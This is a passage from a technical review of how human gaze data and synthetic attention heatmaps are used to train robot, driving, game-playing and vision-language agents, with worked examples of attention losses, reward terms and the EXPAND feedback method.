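A builder relies on this claim whenever they use evidence about one kind of map to justify the other. For instance, an oracle that highlights whole objects imitates annotation, so studies of eye movements provide little evidence about whether it is realistic. The output of a vision-language model that picks out important objects is also closer to annotation than to eye movements.

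What a model describes and what people look at clearly overlap. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) includes a small check in which people compared descriptions written by the vision-language model GPT-4V with heatmaps of where someone had looked. In 74% of cases, the description precisely matched the objects or actions in the gaze regions. The rest described the general scene or missed an object that the person had looked at. This is encouraging for model-generated maps, but a text description doesn't have to specify exact regions, and no human annotators marked the images for this check.

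There are also good reasons to expect gaze and annotations to differ. Guo and colleagues note that players rarely look at their own character, since they usually know where it is, but many would surely mark it if asked what mattered for the next move. People also look at distractors in order to dismiss them, and an annotator would have no reason to mark those. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes fixations that rule out a distractor or check for a missed object, as well as those that find the target.

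The simplest test is to ask demonstrators to mark a sample of their own frames afterwards and measure how much the marks overlap with their gaze. If the overlap is poor, the builder needs to decide whether the synthetic map should imitate the marks or the gaze.

### The map belongs to the current frame

Training usually pairs each heatmap with one image and one action, but people often look at an object before they act on it. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* cites research on everyday activities that found four uses for looking at objects: locating the next one, directing the hand, lining up one object with another and checking the state of something. Someone locating the next object might, for example, look at a cup while their hand is still using a spoon. The walking study fits this pattern, since gaze could hardly have helped predict a stop if people looked at the stopping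 place only after slowing down.

The gap can be large in a fast task. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so a heatmap that is half a second late may highlight a place the car has already passed.

Some tasks tolerate this better than others. The policies in *GazeAct* predict the next 50 movements at once, so gaze that runs slightly ahead may suit them. Pani and colleagues also pool gaze over a short time window, mainly to smooth out tiny eye movements. Deliberate human feedback has its own timing problem, which is why EXPAND uses a 1.8-second feedback window.

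*Atari-HEAD* avoids the timing problem by slowing the game down. Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, and Guo and colleagues say that players' eye movements at that speed were rushed and inaccurate. In the dataset, the game advances almost frame by frame, so players have time to look around before they act. This gives much more precise data, but someone training a car or a robot holding a full glass doesn't get that extra time. An agent that learns from these maps learns from a person with unusually good timing, and a synthetic stand-in based on them will have the same advantage.

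A builder can test whether timing matters by shifting all the maps a few frames earlier or later and retraining. If a shifted version works better, the maps were probably paired with the wrong frames originally. If performance stays the same over a wide range of shifts, the scene may be changing slowly, or the policy may be making little use of the maps.

### Different people look at the same things

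An oracle gives the same map for the same scene every time, as if all trainers were one person. A gaze predictor trained on many people has a similar effect because it tends to average their gaze. Neither can show how an agent copes when its trainers disagree.

Castanheira and colleagues found large and fairly stable differences between people. Neighbouring obstacles strongly influenced some participants and hardly affected others. Some also tended to concentrate on one half of the maze, even when the relevant obstacles were on both sides. Those who did this in mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side also did it in the balanced mazes, with a correlation of 0.88. Running more trials with the same person would not average out such a consistent habit.

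The researchers then added a "spotlight" to the planning model, which averages each obstacle's relevance with that of its neighbours within three squares. The new model predicted people's awareness better than the original, and fitting the spotlight's width to each person improved the predictions further. But the researchers could not find a suitable width for seven of the 35 participants, so they left them out of the personal version. They also urge caution because each person completed few trials.

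If robot operators differ in the same way, the average may be a map that no individual would produce. If half watch the handle and half watch the lid, for example, the average puts weight on both. That could help the policy by covering more of what might matter, but it would poorly predict how the agent will do with one trainer. *GazeAct* pools gaze from 20 operators, and its policies improved, so the operators' differences were evidently too small to ruin the signal. The pooled result can't show whether some operators' gaze was much more useful than others'.

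Differences between people also limit how accurate a predictor can be. The Atari predictor's correlation of 0.56 would be excellent if two players' maps typically correlated at 0.6, but disappointing if they correlated at 0.9. A builder can measure how well people agree by comparing each person's map with the average of everyone else's on the same frames.

### Gaze does not change with the equipment or with the agent's behaviour

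This claim has to hold at least roughly when a predictor learns from people using their own hands and then labels recordings of a robot. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, a study from Toyota and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, tests it most directly. Sixteen people picked up a fork or spoon and placed it in a cup or on a knife rest, and the researchers varied only the equipment.

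Eight participants moved the objects in four ways. In the natural condition they used their bare hands. In the second they held a robot gripper, and in the third they moved a robot arm (the leader) directly. In the fourth they moved the leader while a second arm (the follower) copied it at a distance, with a slight delay and no sense of touch. The other eight participants always used their own hands, but in two conditions they wore a headset that replaced direct sight with either a normal first-person view or a view from above.

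For each attempt, the researchers measured whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the task object for that stage or to the hand or gripper. Gaze was closer to the task object significantly less often with the leader-follower setup than with bare hands, both for picking up and for placing. It was also closer to the task object less often with the view from above than with the first-person headset view. The researchers suggest that people who can't feel the robot's hand have to keep checking it by eye. Participants also rated the leader-follower setup as more work than bare hands.

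During placing, this measure can't separate looking at the gripper from looking at the object it holds. The researchers marked the gripper's position as the point between its fingers, which is also where the fork is once the person has picked it up. Someone who looks at the fork to line it up with the cup therefore counts as looking at the gripper. With every kind of equipment, gaze was less often on the "task object" during placing, which the researchers attribute to people looking back and forth between the held object and its destination.

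They then tested whether these differences affected a robot's performance. They trained one gaze predictor on the gaze from each of the first four conditions and ran all four on the same leader-follower demonstrations. They trained the policies on images that were intact near the predicted gaze point and increasingly covered by a fractal pattern further away. The table shows how many of 16 attempts succeeded, first in the familiar scene and then with distracting objects added.

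| Source of gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, distractors | Place, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Bare hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Handheld gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Leader arm | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Leader-follower | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With only 16 attempts, a difference of two or three successes means little, but placing in the familiar scene fell from 15 successes without gaze to 3 with leader-follower gaze, which is very unlikely to be chance. The results with the handheld gripper were odd. Gaze helped a great deal with picking up but seriously hurt placing, so a builder who tested only picking up would have called it a success.

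Besides the redundancy of gaze at the robot's hand, the researchers suggest that the maps may have been worse because gaze that moves between several things is harder to predict. Measuring each predictor's accuracy on new gaze from the same equipment would help to separate these two explanations. The training method probably contributed too, because the fractal pattern can obscure the cup when the predicted gaze point is on the gripper. The policy then loses information that it had without gaze.

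Pani and colleagues got a different result with the same type of robot. Their operators also controlled the arms remotely, but adding their gaze improved the policy on all 18 real-world tasks, raising the average from 48.1% to 58.6%. The operators watched the robot's own camera images on a screen, and the policy learned from their recorded gaze on those images. Training added a small penalty for attending elsewhere and left the images intact. Any of these differences could explain the better result, so we can't conclude that gaze from remote operation is always harmful.

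Instructions can change gaze too. When the Toyota and Nara researchers told participants to look at the task objects, the participants did so more often with every type of equipment. This remedy is easy to apply, but it made the task feel harder in the headset experiment, and it makes the recordings less like spontaneous gaze and more like annotation.

An agent's mistakes can also take it outside the situations a predictor learned from, as with the driving predictor in *AEGIS*. Guo and colleagues used a predictor because their agents made many more mistakes than the experts and never reached the later stages of the games. But they measured the predictor's accuracy on frames from human play, then used it to study the moments just before an agent lost a life, where it probably had the least training data. Their finding that agents in Ms. Pac-Man attended to much the same things as people and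 still ran into the ghost depends on the predictor being right in those moments.

With the drone, the agent's behaviour even determines the predictor's next image. If the predicted gaze lands on a poster, the camera turns towards it, which moves the poster to the middle of the image, where the predictor starts its next sequence of fixations. One early mistake could keep the camera on the poster for some time. Recording people's gaze on a few hundred frames from the agent's own runs, early and late in training, would show whether the predictions still match where people look in those frames.

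### The person knows what matters

A synthetic heatmap that imitates human attention perfectly is useful only if people attend to the right things. In simple tasks they usually do, but not always. In three of the laboratory mazes, participants on average concentrated on the wrong side, where the planning model placed fewer of the relevant obstacles. They still solved 95% of all the mazes in under 20 seconds, so misplaced attention did not necessarily stop them from reaching the goal. They were also faster on trials where their awareness deviated more from the model. The model's definition of relevance may therefore be incomplete, and if so, an oracle built from it would have the same fault.

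Expertise and time to think also matter. Guo and colleagues report that the *Atari-HEAD* players, who had time to think about each frame, scored about 35 times better than the human players in earlier research. A novice training a robot at normal speed may know much less about where to look.

A person and an agent may also need to look at different things. A person has to watch a remote gripper that the robot can sense directly, but can remember an oxygen level that the agent has to read again. In such cases, human attention is the wrong target for the agent, and predicting gaze more accurately would not solve the problem.

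A builder can check a map against the agent's own needs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, start with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. They blur a small block of the image and measure how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the demonstrated action:

relevance = error with the region blurred − error with the image intact.

If blurring a socket raises the error from 0.002 to 0.010, Zhu and colleagues give the socket a relevance of 0.008. If blurring the wall behind it leaves the error unchanged, the wall's relevance is zero. They train a small network to predict these scores for new images, then train the policy to match the network's maps. On four precise tasks, such as plugging in a connector, average success rose from 77.0% to 91.5% without any human attention data.

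They also compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the relevant regions, which were used only for evaluation. The policy's original attention scored 16.3% for alignment with the boxes, and the learned maps scored 40.3%. So the regions that affected the policy's predictions matched human judgment much better than its original attention did, though considerable disagreement remained.

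The blurring test is limited because it measures what the policy uses, which may be the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can predict actions well from cues that happen to accompany the right ones. If a driving agent has learned to brake when the dashboard indicator comes on, blurring the indicator will raise its error sharply, while blurring the traffic light may have no effect. A human map that correctly highlights the traffic light would then do badly on the test. When the test and the human map disagree, the builder has to find out which is right, for example by testing the agent with the indicator covered.

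### Checks for each assumption

| Assumption | Evidence | Check a builder can run |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what matters for the decision | Fairly good for experts doing a task, weaker for free viewing. Maze planners also noticed irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones. | Compare gaze with the positions of task objects, and see whether it beats a central map and a map of movement. |
| What they do not look at does not matter | Poor. People planned around obstacles without looking at them, and players rarely looked at lives or oxygen. | Blur everything outside the map and see whether a trained policy gets worse. |
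| Gaze and annotation mark the same regions | Partial overlap. 74% of model-written descriptions precisely matched the gaze regions. | Ask demonstrators to mark a sample of their own frames and measure the overlap with their gaze. |
| The map belongs to the current frame | Doubtful in fast tasks, since people often look before they act. | Shift the maps earlier and later, retrain and compare. |
| Different people look at the same things | Stable individual differences in mazes, but pooled gaze from 20 operators still helped robots. | Compare each person's map with the average of the others, and test on people left out of training. |
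| Gaze does not change with the equipment or the agent's behaviour | False for equipment. Leader-follower gaze cut placing from 15 successes in 16 to 3. Little direct evidence on agents' mistakes. | Record a small gaze sample with the final equipment and on the agent's own runs, including its failures. |
| The person knows what matters | Usually true in simple tasks, but people and agents differ in memory and sensors. | Blur regions one at a time, measure the change in the policy's error and investigate any disagreement with the map. |

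## Putting the heatmap into training

A training program can use a heatmap to change what the policy sees, to reward or penalise it, or to act directly on its network as it learns. This choice determines whether the finished agent still needs a heatmap and how much harm an inaccurate heatmap does.

| Route | Heatmap needed after training? | Effect of a wrong heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Mask or crop the image | Usually | Removes information the policy may need |
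| Add the map as an extra input | Yes | Can mislead the policy, but the image stays complete |
| Attention loss | No | Discourages the policy from using the right region |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Usually not | Hides the right region more often during training |
| Reward term | No, unless the map is also an input | Pays the agent for the wrong behaviour |

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) groups earlier gaze methods in a similar way and also describes networks that learn to predict the gaze map alongside the action. Predicting the map is a training exercise, so the agent needs no recorded gaze afterwards. If the map is wrong, the network mostly learns to recognise regions that don't help it act.

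### Masking and cropping the image

A mask multiplies each pixel by its weight in the heatmap, so a weight of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and a weight of 0 turns it black. If the heatmap omits a pedestrian, the policy gets an image without the pedestrian. The demonstration still shows the driver braking, so training will link the braking to something else in the image, which is the kind of error the heatmap was supposed to prevent.

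A policy trained only on masked images also needs masked images when it is deployed. Pani and colleagues note that methods that crop the image or sharpen part of it often require gaze predictions at deployment. The gaze predictor then becomes part of the agent, so its mistakes carry over into the agent's behavior.

Cropping shows a small region in more detail. *Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a vision-language model that answers questions about images. The model first predicts a box around the region it needs, then receives an enlarged crop of that region along with the original image. In training, the crop always comes from the correct box, so the model gets no practice with bad crops. Shao and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad crop by expanding small boxes before cropping, and the model can still look in the original image for whatever the crop missed.

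Prabhakar and colleagues apply a kind of mask to facts instead of pixels. Their system plays Atari games by following logical rules. One network estimates the probability that a fact, such as "the player is close to an enemy", is true in the current frame. Another network predicts a gaze map, and the program adds up the gaze weight inside each object's box. For a fact about two objects with gaze weights s₁ and s₂, it calculates

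s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

and multiplies the fact's probability by s.

Suppose the first network is 90% sure that an enemy is close, and the player has 10% of the gaze and the enemy 50%. Then s is 0.55, and the probability drops from 0.90 to about 0.50. If a fact about the oxygen bar also starts at 0.90 but the bar has only 2% of the gaze, the fact's probability drops to 0.018. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't raise a probability, although Prabhakar and colleagues describe this step as raising the probability of facts that people look at. It only lowers the probability of those facts by less. This "soft" mask can therefore delete overlooked facts nearly as thoroughly as a hard one.

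Their predictor has to keep running after training. They treat gaze as available only in training, but class their method with those that infer the missing information at test time.

A builder can avoid some of these problems by keeping the original images in the training data and adding altered copies. EXPAND does this, blurring the irrelevant regions in the copies.

### Adding the map as another input

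The heatmap can be added to a colour image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, as in ViSaRL. The policy then receives the complete image and a suggestion about where to look. The drone in *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* processes the heatmap and the depth image in separate networks and combines the results before choosing an action.

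The map must be available at deployment, because the policy was trained to use it. A wrong map does more harm if the training maps were always accurate, since the policy may not have learned to find the right object without them. This is a particular risk with maps from a simulator oracle, which may never be wrong. A builder can leave objects out of some training maps, or blank the whole map in, say, one frame in ten, so that the policy learns to work without it.

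*Gaze Prompts* (2026) gives a robot policy gaze cues from a predictor that also takes the written instruction as input. Such a predictor can highlight a cup for one instruction and a bowl for another in the same scene. The predictor and the policy train separately, so the policy's errors can't change the predictor. This keeps the predictor close to recorded gaze, but its training doesn't target the mistakes that make the robot fail.

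### The attention loss, step by step

An attention loss changes what the policy is penalised for during training, without changing its input. Pani and Yang use such a loss with predicted gaze, and *GazeAct* uses the same loss with recorded gaze. The calculation has four steps.

First, the program divides the heatmap into the same patches as the policy's image and adds up the weights in each patch. A real policy might use 256 patches, but suppose there are only four, with totals of 14, 2, 2 and 2.

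Second, it divides each total by the sum of all of them, here 20. This gives the target distribution

G = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

Third, it takes the policy's own attention over the same patches, S, which also adds up to 1.

Fourth, it measures how far S is from G with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(G‖S) = Σ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ),

and adds the result to the main training objective:

total loss = action loss + λ KL(G‖S).

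The divergence is the same sum that Saran and colleagues use as their loss. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

If the policy spreads its attention evenly, S is 0.25 for every patch. The first patch contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.25) ≈ 0.721, and the other three together contribute 3 × 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.275. The divergence is therefore about 0.446 nats.

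Now suppose the policy concentrates on the wrong patch, with S = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The first patch contributes 0.7 × log 7 ≈ 1.362 and the second 0.1 × log(1/7) ≈ −0.195. The last two match their targets and contribute nothing, so the divergence is about 1.168 nats.

The loss also penalizes putting too much attention on the right patch. With S = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is about 0.462, slightly more than for even attention. The loss rewards the policy for reproducing the whole map, including the faint weights around the main object. If those weights come from an arbitrary choice of blob width, the policy learns to copy that choice too.

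The policy's attention comes from a softmax over patch scores, which makes the effect on training easy to calculate. The slope of the penalty with respect to the score of patch j is

λ(Sⱼ − Gⱼ).

When attention is spread evenly, S − G is −0.45 for the first patch and +0.15 for each of the others. Training moves the scores against the slope, so it raises the first patch's score and lowers the rest. These changes shrink to zero as S approaches G.

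The attention loss uses the heatmap only to calculate this penalty. After training, the policy runs without the heatmap predictor, so the predictor can't slow it down or fail during use. When Pani and Yang changed the lighting in LIBERO-Spatial, their policy succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for a policy trained without heatmaps. With camera noise, the figures were 91.3% and 82.1%. A policy that took the heatmap as an input would also have depended on how well the predictor worked on the altered images.

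A wrong map does less damage in the loss than in a mask because the policy still receives the whole image. It can attend to a pedestrian the map omits if doing so improves its actions enough to outweigh the penalty. In Pani and Yang's policy, the loss directly controls only the attention from the written instruction to the image in the last layer of the vision-language module. The parts of the network that produce the actions have their own attention, which the loss doesn't directly control.

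Zhu and colleagues instead apply their loss to the attention from the actions to the image. They also normalize the map across all cameras, whereas Pani and Yang normalize it for each camera separately. With separate normalization, each camera's target adds up to 1, even if a wrist camera shows only the table. Normalizing across cameras allows a useless view to have almost no weight.

Zhu and colleagues also measure distance as the sum of the squared differences between S and G. In the four-patch example, this gives 0.27 for even attention and 0.72 for attention on the wrong patch. The squared distance cannot exceed 2, but the KL divergence grows without limit as the policy's weight on a highlighted patch approaches zero. The squared distance therefore penalizes the policy less when a heatmap highlights something the policy has good reason to ignore.

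### How strong the penalty should be

With λ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.000446 for even attention and 0.001168 for attention on the wrong patch. With λ = 10, the penalties are 4.46 and 11.68. Whether these penalties are large depends on the size of the action loss.

Suppose the heatmap highlights the first patch, but the object the robot has to grasp is in the second. The policy's action loss is 0.05 if it attends mainly to the object, 0.08 if it spreads its attention evenly, and 0.12 if it copies the heatmap. These losses are invented for illustration.

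| Where the policy attends | Action loss | Total loss, λ = 0.001 | Total loss, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to the object | 0.05 | 0.051 | 11.73 |
| Evenly | 0.08 | 0.080 | 4.54 |
| As the heatmap directs | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.12 |

With the small weight, the policy that looks at the object has the lowest total loss, so training can depart from the heatmap. With the large weight, the penalty outweighs the action objective, so the policy that copies the heatmap has by far the lowest total, even though its actions are the worst.

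Pani and Yang found a similar pattern. Across their four sets of simulated tasks, average success was 82.0% without heatmaps, 90.8% with λ = 0.001, 82.2% with λ = 0.01 and 41.6% with λ = 10. *GazeAct* also did best with λ = 0.001, and with λ = 10 it did worse than without gaze.

Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as a soft guide. Their results support that but don't show which weight is best, because the lowest weight they tested, 0.001, was the most successful. A lower one might do better still. The large gap between the tested weights of 0.01 and 10 also leaves it unclear where the severe damage starts.

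A weight of λ = 0.001 won't necessarily suit another policy, because the right value depends on the scale of the action loss and on the size of the attention penalty, which varies with the number of patches and the sharpness of the map. With 256 patches and a target that puts all its weight on one of them, uniform attention gives a penalty of log 256 ≈ 5.5 nats, about 12 times as large as in the four-patch example. *Gaze Prompts* uses Pani and Yang's loss as a baseline and keeps their λ, although it replaces their synthetic gaze with recorded gaze. If λ isn't tuned for the new maps, the attention loss may look worse than it is in a comparison with another method.

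Attention losses also work in reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), people annotate a small set of game frames, and a network called the attention guider learns to annotate the rest. The agent learns to mask patches that are irrelevant to its decision and to label the others with concepts such as "player" or "enemy". Separate penalties apply when its mask or its labels differ from the guider's. After training, the agent can play without the guider, but it still uses the mask. If the guider taught it to hide something important, that information is lost at deployment too.

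After 5 million steps of training, the guided agent scored higher than an ordinary one in five of six Atari games. In Seaquest, its average score was 770, against 438 for the ordinary agent. The exception was Pong, where both did well and the guided agent scored 20.2 against 20.6. But Ji and colleagues also gave the guided agent a different network, so some of the improvement may come from the network. Training the new network without the guider would separate the two effects.

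### Gaze-modulated dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Normally, every part has the same chance of being switched off. Gaze-modulated dropout, which Prabhakar and colleagues list among the earlier methods, uses the gaze map to vary that chance across the image.

For example, the program might switch off 10% of the units that respond to highlighted regions and 70% of those that respond to other regions. The policy then learns mostly from the highlighted regions but sometimes has to use the others. If the map wrongly leaves out a pedestrian, about 30% of the units that respond to the pedestrian remain on at each step, so the policy can still learn about pedestrians, though less easily.

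Developers usually turn dropout off after training, and the agent then no longer needs the heatmap. Some leave it on to estimate the network's uncertainty, and they would have to keep supplying heatmaps. The probability of dropping a unit plays much the same role as λ in the attention loss. If that probability reaches 100% outside the highlighted regions, the dropout becomes a hard mask.

### Rewarding a drone for where it looks

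A reinforcement-learning agent can also receive a reward for following the heatmap. The drone's reward includes

h = w Σ H(p) exp(−α d(p)²) / N,

where H(p) is the heatmap's weight at pixel p, d(p) is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image and N is the number of pixels with any weight at all. The designers set w, the size of the reward, and α, which determines how quickly it falls off away from the centre.

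If w = 1, α = 0.001 and the heatmap has a single bright pixel of weight 1, the reward is exp(−1.6) ≈ 0.20 when that pixel is 40 pixels from the centre. If the drone turns its camera so that the pixel is 10 pixels from the centre, the reward rises to exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

Dividing by N stops the drone from getting a higher reward just because the scene contains more highlighted pixels. But if a second bright pixel is in view, 50 pixels from the centre, the average falls to about 0.49, and the drone could get back to 0.90 by turning until that pixel is out of the picture. So the formula favours keeping one obstacle in view over keeping two, and it isn't obvious that a person would do this or that a drone should.

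The rest of the reward encourages progress towards the destination and penalises jerky movements and closeness to obstacles. The progress reward equals the reduction in distance at each step, so its total over a whole flight doesn't depend on how long the flight takes, whereas the fixation reward accumulates with every step. With a large enough w, a drone could earn more by hovering in front of an obstacle than by finishing its route. The real drone did navigate successfully, but anyone who reuses the fixation term should check for hovering. A penalty for every time step, at least as large as the biggest possible fixation reward, would stop hovering from increasing the total reward.

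After training, the drone no longer uses the reward, but it still takes the heatmap as an input. The depth image comes from the same camera that the heatmap steers, so if the heatmap draws the camera towards a poster, the depth image may no longer cover the flight path.

In an earlier system, the designers had used a reward for observing new parts of the space, which the fixation reward replaced. Flying the drone with each reward would show whether imitating human attention works better than looking at unmapped areas.

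### Spreading one reward over an answer

Language models have a related problem with sparse rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A 200-word answer typically gets one score, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

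Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, use predicted reading time to divide up the score. In place of a heatmap over an image, they have a weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If t is the time a reader would probably spend on a token and R is the score for the whole answer, token i gets

rᵢ = R exp(tᵢ) / Σ exp(tⱼ).

For an answer of four tokens with reading times of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and a score of 1, the shares are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. They add up to the original score. If the score is −1, the tokens with the longest reading times get most of the penalty.

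A second method gives the reward model the predicted gaze as an extra input. Neither method requires gaze prediction after the language model is trained.

The table shows results with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged over three runs. The final score is the improvement over the starting model, as measured by a reward model not used in training.

| Language model | Method | Steps to converge | Final score |
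|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Ordinary RLHF | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |
| LLaMA | Reward divided by gaze | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 |
| LLaMA | Gaze in the reward model | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 |
| Mistral | Ordinary RLHF | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| Mistral | Reward divided by gaze | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |
| Mistral | Gaze in the reward model | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |

Training converged about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, with similar final scores. With another algorithm, GRPO, it was about 1.3 times as fast. The speedup would be useful, particularly because the gaze predictors have at most 125 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the language models.

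The experiment can't show that human gaze caused the saving, because Galliamov and colleagues compare their method with a single reward for the whole answer, but not with an even split across tokens. Any split gives the model earlier feedback. They also cite earlier work that sped up training without human gaze by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention.

The reward may even have been split almost equally among the words. In the paper's analysis of predicted gaze, verbs have an average score of 0.270 and the word "to" has 0.012. If scores on that scale went straight into the formula, a verb would get only about 1.3 times as much of the reward as "to".

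Reading time can also be a poor guide to what makes an answer good. Numbers have an average gaze score of 0.044, less than a fifth of the score for nouns. If an answer is bad because it gives the wrong date, the date may receive less of the penalty than the correct nouns around it. The predictors learned from people who were reading ordinary sentences, not checking a chatbot's answers for errors.

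No people judged the final answers either. The separate reward model agreed with human preferences 69% of the time on one of the two datasets. It gives some protection against a model that has only learned to exploit its training reward, but it is also a substitute for human judgment.

### Rewarding a vision-language model for using the right region

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a vision-language model for basing its answer on the relevant part of an image. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers a question. For each word, the method calculates how much each image patch directly contributed to the model's choice of that word. It then traces these contributions through the reasoning to the answer to produce one saliency map. The saliency reward is the share of the map's weight inside a target box, so 30% earns 0.3.

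The model also gets 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for using the required format. If two answers are both correctly formatted, a correct one therefore always scores at least as much as a wrong one, whatever their saliency maps look like.

Within a group of equally correct answers, however, the saliency reward can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers are correct, four with a saliency reward of 0.30 and four with 0.32. After the division, the first four get −1 and the other four get +1. The target box can therefore determine almost everything the model learns from questions it already answers reliably.

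The origin of the boxes therefore matters. People annotated only some of them, although Gong, Hu and colleagues describe them as human-annotated. The 8,080 examples came from *Visual CoT*, which contains 438,000 questions with boxes. For the roughly 115,000 questions about documents, text in photographs or charts, Shao and colleagues used text-recognition software to find the words that matched the answer and put the box around them. According to the supplement to *Saliency-R1*, the sample keeps the original proportions, so roughly 2,100 of its boxes probably came from software.

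The software already has the answer. If the question asks for the total on an invoice, the box may contain the amount but leave out the word "Total" next to it. A person would need to read both, but the model gets a higher reward for ignoring the label.

Most of the other boxes come from existing datasets of labelled objects. In the largest group, with 136,000 questions, the boxes mark objects mentioned in image captions, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the questions afterwards. Even when people drew the boxes, they weren't marking what they would look at to answer the question. The result is therefore evidence that object and text locations can guide a model, but it provides little evidence about human gaze.

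The saliency reward increased the share of the model's saliency that fell inside the boxes. That share was 19.3% before training. Training raised it to 25.3% without the saliency reward and to 30.1% with it, using the same algorithm both times. The boxes in *Visual CoT* cover about 13% of the image on average, so all three figures are higher than evenly spread saliency would give, but most of the saliency still fell outside the boxes even with the reward.

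Average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the saliency reward than without it. A model trained with only the saliency reward came within 0.6% of the full method. Dropping the reward for correct answers could save money, since checking answers requires another language model. The result also fits the positive correlation that Gong, Hu and colleagues found between looking at the right region and answering correctly.

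A higher saliency score could just mean that the model has learned to produce better-looking maps. The supplement tests this by adding noise to the images. Light noise inside the boxes cut the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points and the original model's by 10.0, so the trained model seems to rely more on the marked regions. The supplement also reports that noise outside the boxes harmed the trained model less, but its figures don't support this, since both models lost 15.4 points when that noise was heavy.

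## A complete example: an oracle that highlights objects in video games

EXPAND, short for "explanation augmented feedback", is an older method tested with both an oracle and real people. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, first tried it on two games with only an oracle. The full version, which Guan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, covers five games and adds a small human trial. Its agents are tiny by current standards, with a small convolutional network and greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, but anyone who builds an oracle for a newer agent has to make much the same choices.

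### The games and the oracle

An EXPAND agent learns from the game's reward and from a trainer's feedback. After every fourth episode (one play of the game), the trainer watches a recording of it, labels the agent's actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that mattered.

In the main experiments, an oracle provides both the verdicts and the boxes. The verdicts come from agents that had already learned the games. Guan and colleagues took the Atari agents from a public collection, Atari Zoo, and trained their own for Pixel-Taxi. To produce the boxes, they wrote rules by hand for each game.

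| Task | Goal | What the rules highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi | Pick up the right passenger on a grid and drive to the destination | The taxi, the right passenger and the destination |
| Pong | Win rallies | The ball and both paddles |
| Enduro-1000 | Overtake as many cars as possible in 1,000 steps | The player's car, the lanes and the cars ahead |
| Asterix | Reach targets and avoid enemies | The player, the closest targets and the enemies in nearby lanes |
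| Montezuma's Revenge | Solve the first room within 1,000 steps | The player and, depending on where the player is, the monster, key, ladders or platforms |

Whoever wrote these rules already knew a good deal about how to win. In Pixel-Taxi, several passengers stand on the grid in positions that change every episode, and the agent gets a reward only for delivering the right one. Working out which one that is makes up a large part of the task, and the boxes mark that passenger from the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, someone had to decide when the key matters and when a ladder does, which is hard to do without knowing the route through the room. The rules for Pong required the least knowledge, but someone still had to decide that the opponent's paddle counts, and a person who mostly watches the ball might have left it out.

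The verdicts need even more advance knowledge, because they come from an agent that can already play. That is fine for comparing training methods on familiar games, but nobody could build this oracle for a task that no agent has learned, which is where a human trainer would be most useful. When EXPAND learns a game from fewer samples, the count also leaves out the samples used to train the oracle.

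### Learning from "good" and "bad"

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN). For each situation s and action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. It then normally picks the action with the highest value. The advantage of an action is its value minus the highest value available:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − max Q(s, ·).

The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. EXPAND treats a verdict as a claim about this number. "Good" means that the advantage should be zero, and "bad" means that it should be negative. The advantage loss penalises the network when it disagrees:

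- If the trainer calls action a good, the loss is max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a).
- If the trainer calls action a bad and the network ranks it best, the loss is Q(s, a) − (Q(s, b) − m), where b is the second-best action and m is a margin of 0.05.
- If the trainer calls action a bad and the network already ranks it below another action, the loss is zero.

Suppose that in one frame of Pong the network assigns values of 0.60 to moving up, 0.50 to staying put and 0.40 to moving down. If the trainer labels staying put as good, the loss is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and training pulls the two values together. If the trainer labels moving up as bad, the loss is 0.60 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.15. Labeling moving down as bad changes nothing, since it already has the lowest value.

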